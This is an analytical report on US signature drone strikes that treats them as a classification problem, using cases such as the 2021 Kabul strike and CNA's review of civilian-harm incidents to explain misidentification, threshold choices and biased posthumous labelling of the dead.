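# What the signature strike record teaches about automated target classification error

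## What is a signature strike, and how is it like a classifier?

A signature strike is an attack on people whom the attacker cannot name but whose observed behaviour fits a pattern, or "signature", associated with fighters. The practice is best known from the American drone campaigns of the 2000s and 2010s, in which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the US military fired on unidentified people in Pakistan's tribal areas and later in Yemen. In *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, a legal study, Heller (2013) held that signature strikes made up the vast majority of US drone attacks up to that time.

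A personality strike, by contrast, is an attack on a named person on an approved target list. In MPR News' *Who will drones target?* (2012), officials said that the Pentagon's list held about two dozen names and that the CIA kept its own, which overlapped with it. One of the men listed, a British-Lebanese citizen named al-Berjawi, died on the outskirts of Mogadishu when drones destroyed his car after days of surveillance. The analysts watching that car had to decide whether the man inside was al-Berjawi, whereas analysts planning a signature strike have to decide whether a stranger is a fighter. They are assigning a person to a class, and software built to pick out unnamed people as targets has to do the same. The record of signature strikes is therefore evidence about how hard this task is, whether analysts or software perform it.

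### The patterns officials described

No US administration has published its list of signatures. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collects descriptions that officials, most of them anonymous, gave to the press between 2008 and 2013. Some signatures are acts that few civilians would ever perform, such as assembling a car bomb in a compound. Others concern movement or company, such as travelling in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound or "consorting with known militants". Dennis Blair, a former Director of National Intelligence, described armed men "getting into pickup trucks and heading towards the Afghanistan border", or taking part in a training exercise. Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, gave the loosest definition, "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". He added that one man's combatant was another man's "chump who went to a meeting",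 so his definition seems more like a complaint about the practice than a written criterion.

Officials described a tighter rule for Yemen. They said it required signs of a plot against Americans, such as a truck fitted out to attack the embassy in Sanaa, and did not cover foot soldiers fighting the Yemeni government. Outside experts told ProPublica that some strikes there still seemed to have hit local militants.

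Officials based the signatures on what they called "pattern of life" analysis, a record of the routine of a person or place. HeraldNet's May 2010 story *U.S. drones get wider leeway to kill militants* described analysts building these records from the drones' own cameras and other sources. Officials insisted that this work was thorough and could involve days of watching. But even a long and careful record is useful only to the extent that it distinguishes fighters from everyone else. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *The Drone War Doctrine We Still Know Nothing About*, Senator John McCain asked John Brennan, then the nominee for CIA director, how the administration could avoid killing civilians in places where virtually all men carry weapons.

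### From 2008 to the present

The first public sign of the practice came in February 2008, when the *New York Times* reported an arrangement between Washington and Islamabad. Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* reports that American operators afterwards no longer had to confirm a leader's identity before firing. They could hit a convoy that looked like one carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders, provided they judged the risk to civilians to be low. By that summer the requirement had loosened to what a Bush administration official called "a sort of 'reasonable man' standard". When Barack Obama first learned that the CIA did not necessarily know whom it was killing, he reportedly answered "That's not good enough for me", but then let the practice continue.

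The practice grew quickly, and strikes in Pakistan reached about 120 in 2010. *CIA drones target unnamed suspects in Pakistan* (2010), by the journalists' association IRE, summarises *Los Angeles Times* reporting from that May. It notes that the United States acknowledged killing more than 500 people since 2008, and that the CIA had no names, or only fragmentary information, for the vast majority of them. In April 2012 Obama also authorised signature strikes in Yemen. By then the CIA had renamed them "terrorist attack disruption strikes".

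Zenko would start the history earlier, with the November 2002 drone attack in Yemen that killed Abu Ali al-Harithi, a suspect in the bombing of the USS *Cole*, and five other men in his vehicle. The CIA did not know who the other men were, but an analyst had recognised al-Harithi's voice on a satellite phone, so by the definitions used here it was a personality strike.

In May 2013 Obama signed rules for strikes outside recognised war zones. His administration released a redacted version in August 2016, which *Presidential Policy Guidance* (Siemion, 2017) reprinted with an introduction. The rules required "near certainty" that a lawful target was present and that no non-combatant would be harmed, and officials had to use all reasonably available means to identify the target. But the rules had a separate track for targets "other than identified" high-value terrorists. The unredacted examples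 on that track are objects, such as vehicle bombs and explosives stores, and the redactions make it impossible to tell whether it also covered groups of men. The CIA's campaign in Pakistan was reportedly exempt from the rules for at least the first year.

Signature strikes continued after these reforms. *Clarifying the Rules for Targeted Killing*, a 2016 RAND study by Davis, McNerney and Greenberg, sorted US strikes by type of target and listed attacks in Somalia in July 2015 and in Pakistan in February 2016 under suspected affiliates "based on behavior". It also listed a June 2015 strike that killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi, the head of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. The CIA had targeted a pattern of activity and learned only afterwards that it had hit him.

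Donald Trump replaced the guidance with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), which no longer required agencies proposing a campaign to separate identified high-value targets from other ones. Obama's rules had required that the particular target pose a "continuing, imminent threat"; the new rules required that the group pose such a threat or be engaged in hostilities against the United States. This change made it much more important to decide correctly who belongs to the group. The ACLU, which had sued to obtain the text, warned of grave risks to civilians.

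Joe Biden suspended those rules on taking office, and *Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones*, a law-journal article, described signature strikes as "largely phased out". But in February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that widened the range of people commanders could target, which he confirmed after CBS News published *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. A senior defence official conceded to the network that the lower threshold raised the risk of flawed decisions. Officers could now strike members of designated terrorist groups without White House approval, an official told Air Force Times (2025). By early November 2026 the United States had announced 91 airstrikes in Somalia that year, according to DeCamp (2026), and its Africa Command had stopped giving casualty estimates. How many of the 91 were signature strikes is not public. A member of Congress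 told The Intercept (2025) that Pentagon officials had said they need not positively identify the people aboard the alleged drug boats they attack.

### The strike as a classification

A classifier is a procedure that assigns each case to a class using its measurable features. An email filter does this with messages. A signature strike does something similar with people, and its steps correspond fairly closely to those of a classifier.

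In a signature strike, the measurements, called features, include the person's apparent sex and age, a visible weapon, the vehicle, the direction of travel, the person's associates and the buildings the person visits. The analyst weighs these to judge how likely it is that the person is a fighter. Davis and colleagues call this kind of targeting "probabilistic" and ask when, if ever, a probability of affiliation is enough to justify a strike.

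The threshold is the level of confidence required to strike. "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it" is a low threshold and "near certainty" is a high one, but neither is a number. The threshold can also depend on who might be harmed. According to Gulf News, officials reviewing the Trump-era rules in 2021 found that in practice, for some countries, operators needed near certainty that no women or children would be harmed but only "reasonable certainty" for civilian adult men.

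A person who crosses the threshold is flagged, which here means being nominated for attack or attacked. Afterwards, someone records the dead person as a fighter or a civilian. That record is the label, and it can be wrong. Under one reported US rule, officials counted military-age males (an informal category for men and older boys) in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later cleared them. The ground truth is whether the person was actually a fighter or a civilian.

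Four quantities describe how well any such procedure works, and an invented example makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose 100 men live in a valley, 20 of them are fighters, and analysts flag 23 of the 100.

| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 72 | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of fighters in the population being searched, here 20 of 100, or 20 per cent. The miss rate is the share of fighters the analysts fail to flag, 5 of 20, or 25 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of civilians they wrongly flag, 8 of 80, or 10 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged people who are fighters, 15 of 23, or about 65 per cent.

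People often confuse the last two. An official could truthfully say that this operation wrongly flags only 10 per cent of civilians, and a critic could truthfully reply that about 35 per cent of the people it flags are civilians. Both percentages count the same eight men, but the official divides by all the civilians and the critic divides by everyone flagged.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the analysts become stricter, they might flag only 10 fighters and 2 civilians. Precision rises to 83 per cent and the false alarm rate falls to 2.5 per cent, but the analysts miss half the fighters. A looser standard might catch 18 fighters but also flag 32 civilians, for a precision of 36 per cent. The only way to reduce both errors is to find features that separate the two groups better.

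McCain's question about weapons was a question about features. If 19 of the valley's 20 fighters and 72 of its 80 civilians carry rifles, analysts who flag every armed man will miss only one fighter. But their precision will be 19 out of 91, or 21 per cent, barely better than the 20 per cent they would get by picking men at random. A half-built car bomb is a far stronger feature, but analysts will see one far less often.

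### Why "fighter" is a hard class

The table's columns require each man to be clearly a fighter or not. In law, a fighter is someone who may be attacked because they belong to an armed force or group, or because they take a direct part in hostilities. The 2013 US guidance that Siemion reprinted drew the line in much the same place, but also denied protection to anyone targetable in national self-defence. Membership and participation depend on a person's role and conduct over time, while an overhead camera records a figure, a route and perhaps a rifle.

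The law makes even finer distinctions. Davis and colleagues explain that the International Committee of the Red Cross separates people with a "continuous combat function" in an armed group, who are legitimate targets, from people who have merely joined in a particular hostile act, who may not be. Two men in the same truck could fall into different categories. Whether a state may kill either man also depends on whether the violence in the area amounts to an armed conflict, which footage of the truck cannot establish. If it does not, human rights law applies, and a state may kill only to protect life and only when it has no other means. After a 2010 attack in Afghanistan that killed at least 15 unarmed civilians, the drone crew recognised the error and said there had been "no way to tell" from where they sat.

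Defenders of signature strikes reasonably point out that soldiers have always killed enemies whose names they did not know. Jennifer Daskal, a law professor and former Justice Department attorney, told reporters in an article carried by Common Dreams that traditional war involves no duty to identify each person, as long as there are reasonable grounds to believe the target belongs to the enemy force. She is right, so the missing name is not what makes signature strikes error-prone. In a traditional war, soldiers can classify most targets by their uniforms. Daskal added that the determination is much harder against a clandestine enemy. The law also presumes that a person is a civilian, and in a talk that UCLA wrote up, Heller doubted whether the United States had demanded enough evidence to overcome that presumption.

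A tank is easier to identify from sensor data than a fighter is. The 2017 US rules define military objectives partly as objects that contribute to military action by their "nature", and the hull, gun and tracks that make a tank a target are also what a sensor picks up. Decoys and bad weather still cause mistakes, but an engineer can photograph thousands of known tanks, train a detector on the pictures and inspect the wreck after a strike. Nobody can build a similar set of pictures of known fighters, because a picture does not show whether someone is a fighter. Shoker (2018), in *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare*, quotes a 2008 article in which the American officer Michael Flynn and two colleagues called the insurgent a "low-contrast foe", unlike airfields and warships. They recommended more surveillance, which gives a classifier better features but does not settle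 whether a person is a lawful target.

### Where the comparison stops

Apart from experiments such as SKYNET, a US program that applied machine learning to Pakistani phone records, the signatures seem to have relied on human judgement. A fixed algorithm gives the same answer to the same input, and its designers can look up the threshold, whereas analysts may treat the same convoy differently from one week to the next. Analysts may also know more than the published signatures suggest. For example, someone who approved an attack on men in pickup trucks could also have had an informant's report or an intercepted call. The strikes therefore show what goes wrong when people infer fighter status from behaviour, but they can't be used to calculate the error rate of any software.

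They also do not readily yield an error rate for the analysts. The criteria were secret even from most of Congress. Senior Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee wrote to the attorney general in May and December 2012 to ask how the administration distinguished legitimate terrorist targets from insurgents who had no quarrel with the United States. They had received no answer by February 2013.

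Outsiders also often cannot tell which strikes were signature strikes. When a well-known militant dies, the attack looks like a personality strike, but a former military official claimed that the CIA killed most of the people on its list without knowing they were there. A personality strike can just as easily look like a signature strike. According to Common Dreams, it may have taken as many as 16 attempts to kill the Pakistani Taliban leader Baitullah Mehsud in 2009, and an outsider looking at one of the failures would have seen only unnamed dead. Calculating an error rate requires the total number of signature strikes, and nobody outside the US government has a reliable count.

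## How were civilians mistaken for fighters?

Investigators have reconstructed several strikes in which American forces killed civilians, sometimes showing minute by minute what the analysts saw and how they interpreted it. Most of these inquiries concern the military. No comparable official account is public for the best-known alleged errors in Pakistan and Yemen, such as the March 2011 attack on a meeting at Datta Khel or the December 2013 attack on a wedding convoy near Radda. So in most of the best-documented cases, the attackers judged people they could not name by their behaviour, as in a signature strike, but were often acting under rules for self-defence.

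### The Uruzgan convoy, 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a dozen American special operations soldiers were looking for insurgents near the village of Khod, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. A Predator drone was following two SUVs and a pickup truck, packed with people, on a dirt road three and a half miles away. According to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, the vehicles were closing in on the soldiers.

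The drone's crew, at a base in Nevada, concluded that insurgents were on their way to attack. According to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, the special forces thought the convoy was a Taliban unit trying to outflank them. CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths* reports that commanders judged it was bringing reinforcements to the village. The convoy's movements were consistent with both explanations. Attack helicopters fired missiles and rockets into the vehicles, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12 (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, 2010).

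Everyone in the convoy was a civilian. *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, by the geographer Derek Gregory in Geographical Imaginations, recounts that they came from a cluster of poor villages in Daikundi, the next province. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, ordered an investigation and released a redacted report three months later. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quoted its central finding, that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything but an attacking force. The crew said afterwards that there had been "no way to tell", but the investigators evidently thought there had been signs. They also blamed the command posts, and McChrystal punished six officers.

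The strike was a defensive one during a ground operation, so it was not strictly a signature strike. But as in a signature strike, the crew had to decide whether strangers were fighters from their route and a distant view of the group.

### Two hostages in Pakistan, 2015

In January 2015 an American drone strike on an al-Qaeda compound in Pakistan killed two aid workers held hostage there, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. It was a signature strike as this report uses the term. When the White House disclosed the deaths that April, it said that an al-Qaeda leader who also died had not been the specific target and that officials had not known he was there. Officials had classified the compound correctly, but they had miscounted the people inside and had not known about the hostages.

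Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US military, was not surprised. Quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, he recalled that between 2006 and 2009 commanders in Afghanistan investigated each such incident, changed their guidance and promised to prevent a repeat, but that the incidents continued, and he expected the same to happen again.

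### The pickup near El Buur, 2018

On 1 April 2018, 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed left El Buur, Somalia, with her four-year-old daughter Mariam to visit her brother. She could not reach him by phone, so she and Mariam took a lift with some men in a pickup loaded with mattresses. The Intercept (2023) obtained the military's investigation of what followed through a freedom of information request.

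A Special Operations task force watched the truck on live video and logged each passenger who got in or out as an "ADM", short for adult male. Its members argued over whether the truck held four people or five. Their most experienced analyst later reviewed the footage several times and counted six, and Somali government sources said there were seven. After the first missile hit, the task force saw what it took to be one survivor running away and fired again. The survivor was Luul, who was carrying Mariam. The next day US Africa Command announced that it had killed "five terrorists" and no civilians.

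The task force was right about some of the people in the vehicle. Somali sources identified the driver as the local police chief of al-Shabab, the armed group that controlled the area, and another man as one of its tax collectors. The sources were unsure whether a poet and a community elder were members or merely had to deal with the group because they lived under its control. A fifth man was a 20-year-old student on his way home for the holidays.

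The Somali press contradicted the announcement immediately, and by the following month the task force had appointed an officer to investigate. He found that one of the "adult males" had been a woman with a child. He considered time "the biggest factor" because the team had felt pressure to strike quickly after months of preparation. He also noted that some members had no experience of analysing drone video, but he still concluded that the team had followed the rules. Africa Command did not admit the two deaths until April 2019, and the public could not read the investigation until November 2023. The Intercept concluded from the investigation that the Americans had no idea who they were targeting, which would make this close to a signature strike.

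### The white Corolla in Kabul, 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians at the airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of U.S. Central Command, described what followed in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Over 36 hours his forces received more than 60 reports of further attacks being prepared, and the reports repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. On the morning of 29 August, as many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that ISIS-K planners were thought to use. A white Corolla stopped there at 8:52, and the drones followed it for eight hours.

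The table combines McKenzie's account with later findings about the driver from Human Rights Watch's *When Targeted Killings Become Tragic Mistakes* (2021) and Verdict's *A Tragic Mistake* (2021).

| What the drones showed | How the strike team read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops at the watched compound and the men collect a bag | Contact with attack planners | Ordinary work travel |
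| The car twice visits another compound | A place of unknown purpose | The office of an American aid organisation |
| Men load the boot | Explosives | Jugs of water, because the driver's neighbourhood had a shortage |
| The car backs into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport | A bomb minutes from its target | The driver's home |
| A fireball follows the missile | Explosives going off in the car | Most likely a propane tank behind it |

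The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a long-standing employee of the aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Three days later, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack "righteous". Central Command had acknowledged within hours that civilians might have died, but continued to defend the choice of target until reporters from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* retraced Ahmadi's day. McKenzie admitted the error on 17 September.

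McKenzie classed the attack as self-defence against an imminent threat and said his officers had needed "reasonable certainty", a lower threshold than the near certainty that Obama's rules required. But the reasoning was that of a signature strike, because his forces did not know the driver's name and chose the car, he said, "based on its movement" at a place they already suspected.

### How the errors arose

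Fighters and civilians do many of the same things. In *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis report for the Joint Staff, Lewis wrote that misidentifications in Afghanistan often began when soldiers believed someone was about to attack them. People had looked hostile because they were digging beside a road that troops used or had driven on towards a checkpoint after a warning. Drivers often had innocent reasons for not stopping. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) explains that dust hid the soldiers' gestures and that some units warned drivers with green lasers, which the drivers took as a signal to go ahead.

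A second look sometimes revealed a feature that better distinguished civilians from fighters. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two figures digging in a road and suspected they were laying a bomb. The crew did not have to fire immediately, so they moved to another vantage point, where they could clearly see that the figures were children.

Eight hours of surveillance did not help in Kabul, because the analysts interpreted everything they saw through their first suspicion, that they were following a bomber. On drone video, men loading water look like men loading explosives. Each interpretation made the next seem more plausible, although all of them rested on the first. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people and traced the deaths to a series of assumptions made during that time, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He named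 confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, as one cause. *Hidden Negligence*, Lewis's article in Just Security, reports that Said thought the same bias had also led the military to take the fireball as proof of a bomb.

Lewis also found a procedural fault. The strike team apparently did not consult the systems that the military uses to avoid hitting humanitarian sites, which should have included the aid organisation's address. Targeting staff routinely check whether a suspect has visited places linked to a threat, but they have no matching routine for places that would suggest he is a civilian. The stop at the suspected compound therefore counted against Ahmadi, while the two stops at his office did not count in his favour. If evidence can only raise a person's score, anyone whom analysts watch for long enough will begin to look like a fighter. CNA's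 *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* finds the same one-sidedness behind the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz.

Extra surveillance time improves decisions only if someone uses it to look for signs that the target is a civilian. This limits the usual defence of surveillance, that more of it leads to better decisions. McKenzie said that the Kabul strike was not rushed, but also that his forces had lacked the time to establish a pattern of life. He argued that future strikes in Afghanistan would allow that time and so should not be judged by this one. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that Said agreed the short timeline had made careful analysis difficult, and that he limited his recommendations to similar self-defence strikes. They have a point, since the team expected another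 bombing at any moment. But the task force in Somalia had spent months preparing and still mistook a woman for a man in the final rush.

Other victims died because the crews who fired had not noticed them. The children in Kabul were outside the frame of the drone's video, according to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), but CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reported that one child was visible two minutes before the launch and went unseen in real time. CIA staff reportedly did see children but could not warn the drone's operators in time. Lewis wrote in Just Security that drone operators tend to zoom in on the target just before they fire. Crews in Afghanistan had learned to zoom out first and check for passers-by, but the lesson did not last. He also found that in 2010 and 2011 drones there were ten times more likely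 than crewed aircraft to harm civilians. He thought a major reason was that someone often had information that would have stopped the attack but did not get it to the person approving it.

Lewis and Ilachinski propose software to address some of these failures. One program would raise an alert when a person walks into the target area, and another would detect when a drone tracking a suspect's vehicle has switched to a different one. These tasks are much easier to define than deciding who is a fighter. Anyone can check whether the Kabul video shows a child, but the video can't establish whether the driver belonged to ISIS-K.

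The attackers also treated association as membership. Donald Bolduc, who led US special operations in Africa in 2017, told The Intercept that all military-age males counted as legitimate targets if analysts saw them with suspected al-Shabab members in the group's territory. Under that rule, the student in the pickup was a target because of whom he was travelling with. McKenzie insisted that the suspicion about the compound in Kabul had been correct, since rockets flew from it towards the airport the following day. Even if he was right, going to the compound was weak evidence that the visitor was a fighter. Contact with an armed group distinguishes fighters from civilians least well where the group governs and its fighters are most numerous, because everyone there has to pay its taxes, obey its police and perhaps accept a lift from its members.

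### Lewis's review of 2,000 incidents

The best evidence that these four strikes were not isolated cases comes from Lewis and colleagues at CNA, who have analysed about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. The incidents took place in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, and include checkpoint shootings and artillery fire as well as air strikes. The Yemeni material covers attacks by the Saudi-led coalition. Using a method CNA first developed to study friendly fire, the analysts reconstruct each incident from investigation reports, operational records and data from combat systems. They add press reports and information from civil society groups where they can.

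Lewis and Ilachinski sort the results under two main causes. In a misidentification, the attackers aim at civilians they believe are a military target. They may have misperceived the civilians' appearance or behaviour, as in Uruzgan. Or they may have attached correct information about a real fighter to the wrong person, which Lewis and Ilachinski call misassociation. This can happen when a drone loses one car and picks up another, or when one crew passes a location to the next and someone else is there by then.

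In collateral damage, by contrast, the target is valid but the attack harms civilians nearby. Commanders sometimes expect and accept this harm. In the incidents CNA studied, they more often did not know that civilians were present, or the weapon missed or had unforeseen effects. The hostage deaths in Pakistan fall into this category. The Kabul strike falls into both categories, because the team misjudged the driver and overlooked the children.

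CNA has since divided the same cases more finely, into 12 pathways to harm. Its most recent summary (CNA, 2024) groups the underlying failures into four types: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, cognitive bias and false assumptions, and neglect of measures that would have reduced the harm. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021), which Lewis co-wrote, attributes the vast majority of the incidents to human error, in which people either missed the civilians or mistook them for combatants.

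Lewis says that about half of the incidents in Afghanistan were misidentifications, but this figure does not apply to all 2,000 incidents. His 2013 report for the Joint Staff called misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan and cited *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), a study that General David Petraeus had supported. That study described its material as "ranging from robust to mixed quality to nonexistent". Reliable counts of civilian casualties in Afghanistan began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war.

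In the Afghan figure, "half" is a share of the incidents that harmed civilians, not of all strikes, so it is compatible with very different rates of misidentification across all strikes. If 20 of 1,000 strikes harm civilians, 10 of them through misidentification, then 1 per cent of all strikes hit people who had been misidentified. If 200 of the 1,000 harm civilians, 100 of them through misidentification, the share is still half, but the rate across all strikes is 10 per cent.

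The finding still mattered because the military had assumed that nearly all civilian harm was collateral damage. Commanders responded with measures to reduce collateral damage, but incidents kept rising between 2006 and 2008. Precise weapons do not protect civilians who are mistaken for fighters and targeted. After Lewis's team identified the actual causes in 2009, commanders changed their guidance on air strikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year. This is CNA's assessment of its own advice, but it does suggest that some of these errors are avoidable.

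A 2018 Joint Staff review contradicted this finding, asserting that the military had no misidentification problem. According to Lewis, the review based this largely on interviews with military personnel. Interviews are a poor way to detect misidentification because people who hit the wrong target usually still believe it was the right one. Lewis and a fellow contributor, Sarah Holewinski, added a dissenting footnote.

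### Why the known errors cannot give a rate

The confirmed cases came to light because of circumstances that most strikes lack. Weinstein and Lo Porto were Westerners whose governments had to account for them. Ahmadi died in a capital full of security cameras, where American newspapers had years of experience. According to a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The August 29 Drone Strike in Kabul* (2021), strikes in the remote parts of Nuristan in Afghanistan, Marib in Yemen and Lower Shabelle in Somalia have had no such coverage. The details of the El Buur case emerged only after more than five years and a records request. Members of the task force had told the investigator that nothing about the strike was unusual.

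The military also can't be relied on to find the remaining errors itself. Lewis observes that misidentifications are hard to detect even after the strike, because the belief that led to the attack also biases the assessment of its results. A team that was sure it was watching five terrorists will tend to report that the strike killed five terrorists.

The confirmed errors are therefore a minimum, and they are also unrepresentative, because dead men, unlike dead children, usually can't be recognised as civilians. At El Buur the Americans eventually acknowledged the woman and the girl as civilians, but not the student, whom Somali officials also described as a civilian. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent strikes that killed women and children and underrepresent strikes that killed only men wrongly judged to be fighters. The second kind matters more for signature strikes, which rely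 entirely on judging whether unknown men are fighters.

Said spent 45 days investigating the Kabul strike, which had gone wrong. No one carries out an inquiry like that when the dead man turns out to have been a bomber, so no one knows how often analysts make a similar chain of assumptions and are right. The investigations can establish that confirmation bias contributed to an error, but not how much it raises the risk of one. This also limits what Said and Lewis can claim about Kabul. Said called it a "very unique strike", and Lewis replied that he had seen its failures many times before. Lewis's 2,000 incidents are convincing evidence that the strike was not unique, but they do not show how common such failures are among all strikes.

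Calculating an error rate requires both a full count of strikes and a reliable finding for each one. In Afghanistan, Lewis's team came fairly close to having both. It divided the number of strikes known to have harmed civilians by the total, and in January 2011 it warned commanders that the ratio had begun to rise for several types of operation. But it still counted undetected misidentifications as successes.

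## How were the unidentified dead labelled?

Officials who label the dead after a strike (posthumous labelling) sometimes do not know who the people were. They then assign a default label, the one they use when they have no further evidence. American officials, a person who leaked military slides and Israeli intelligence sources have all described defaults that favoured "fighter". The US government has denied applying a blanket rule of that kind.

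### The rule reported in 2012

*Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012), published in the *New York Times* in May 2012, is the best-known account. It drew on interviews with three dozen of Obama's current and former advisers. Several administration officials said that Obama had accepted a method that "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants". The method counted a dead man as a civilian only if there was "explicit intelligence posthumously proving" his innocence. The words "in effect" suggest that the officials were describing how the counting worked in practice, and no one has published a written rule requiring it.

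Counterterrorism officials defended the method as simple logic, saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or found with a top al-Qaeda operative, were probably up to no good. One official called al-Qaeda insular and paranoid, and said that "innocent neighbors don't hitchhike rides in the back of trucks" carrying guns and bombs to the border.

This argument has some force. If nine out of ten men found with a senior al-Qaeda operative are fighters, labelling all ten as fighters produces one mistake, while labelling them all as civilians produces nine. The default can therefore be a sensible best guess about each man. But it can't be used to check whether the strike hit the right people, because it assumes that the men near the target were fighters, which is what the check is supposed to test. Civilians also do accept lifts from members of armed groups, as two of the dead near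 El Buur had done, although that pickup carried mattresses, not bombs.

Becker and Shane reported that the CIA's accounting had troubled several officials outside the agency so much that they took their concerns to the White House. One called it "guilt by association" and said it had produced "deceptive" estimates. The official was bothered by the reasoning that "there were seven guys, so they must all be militants", and added, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

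The dispute mattered because the administration was citing very low civilian death tolls. In June 2011 John Brennan, then Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that there had not been "a single collateral death" for nearly a year. ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths* connected this claim to the counting method. Another senior official said that fewer than ten civilians had been killed in Pakistan under Obama and blamed higher counts on militant propaganda. Three former senior intelligence officials told the *Times* they did not believe the number could be so low.

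A year later NBC News reviewed classified CIA records of strikes in Pakistan over 14 months from September 2010. According to NBC Los Angeles' *CIA Didn't Always Know Who Drone Strikes Killed*, the agency classed about a quarter of the dead as "other militant", a label it used when it could not determine a person's affiliation. According to Human Rights First's *Who's the US Killing in Pakistan* (2013), the records listed only one civilian among roughly 600 dead. It is hard to believe that the CIA had good evidence that all the others were fighters when it could not determine the affiliation of about 150 of them, though it may sometimes have had such evidence without knowing a man's group. The 14 months also include the March 2011 attack on the meeting at Datta Khel.

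### The denial

In July 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities*. The summary covered 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between January 2009 and the end of 2015. It estimated that they killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. A footnote added that men of military age could be non-combatants and that it was "not the case that all military-aged males in the vicinity of a target" counted as combatants.

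The main text went further, stating that the non-combatant total included people for whom there was "an insufficient basis for assessing that the deceased is a combatant". Under that rule, an unidentified man would count as a civilian unless analysts had evidence that he was a combatant, the reverse of what the *Times* had described.

ODNI also said that analysts judged whether someone belonged to an armed group by asking whether the person did the work of a soldier, gave or carried out orders within the group, or had committed acts that showed real integration into it. They used video, informants, intercepted communications and accounts from local officials, some of it collected after the strike. An analyst who did all of this for each dead man would produce a much better label than any default could, and would have evidence that outsiders lacked.

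The footnote contradicts the *Times* less directly than it seems to. It denies that *all* men near a target counted as combatants, but Becker and Shane had reported an exception for men whom later intelligence cleared. The administration had already used almost the same sentence in a memo. PBS's *Why the U.S. Doesn't Always Know Who It's Killing in Drone Strikes* pointed out that the memo left "combatant" undefined, and Common Dreams' *6 Months After Obama Promised to Divulge More on Drones* (2013) observed that the memo did not require anyone to identify the dead.

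The sentence about an "insufficient basis" contradicts the reported rule, but ODNI did not say how much evidence was sufficient. If being in a suspect compound with a known militant was enough, analysts would have classed very few men as doubtful, and the two rules would have produced nearly the same record.

The practice may also have changed. Former military and intelligence officials told the *Los Angeles Times* in the week of the release that, until recently, the government had labelled young men as militants by default, according to The Intercept's *Obama Administration Finally Releases Its Dubious Drone Death Toll* (2016). If so, the *New York Times* could have been right about 2012 and ODNI about 2016. But ODNI's totals go back to 2009. It said that agencies might reassess a strike when new information appeared, but it did not say that anyone had relabelled the men killed under the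 earlier practice. Tayler (2016), a researcher at Human Rights Watch, concluded that the data were too obscure for anyone to know whether the low toll was accurate.

### Operation Haymaker

In October 2015 The Intercept published slides from Operation Haymaker, a classified American campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. The slides cover January 2012 to February 2013, when special operations forces were hunting al-Qaeda and Taliban members in Kunar and Nuristan provinces. The intelligence source who leaked the slides had worked on such missions and said that each one began as a search for one particular person. The air attacks were therefore personality strikes, and cannot be used to measure how well analysts recognise unnamed fighters. But they also killed many other people, and the slides record how the military labelled them.

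The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* gives the most detailed figures for a five-month stretch in 2012, when 27 airstrikes killed 155 people whom the military labelled "enemy killed in action", or EKIA. Only 19 people were "jackpots", the military's word for an intended target who was killed or captured. The table in the slides does not make clear whether the 155 include the 19. The share of the dead who were not the intended targets is 88 per cent if they do and 89 per cent if they don't. Over the full 14 months, airstrikes killed 219 people and produced about 35 jackpots.

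The military appears to have scored the campaign differently, dividing 19 jackpots by 27 missions for a success rate of 70 per cent. This calculation leaves out everyone else who died, so a strike that killed only the intended target would count the same as one that killed him and ten others.

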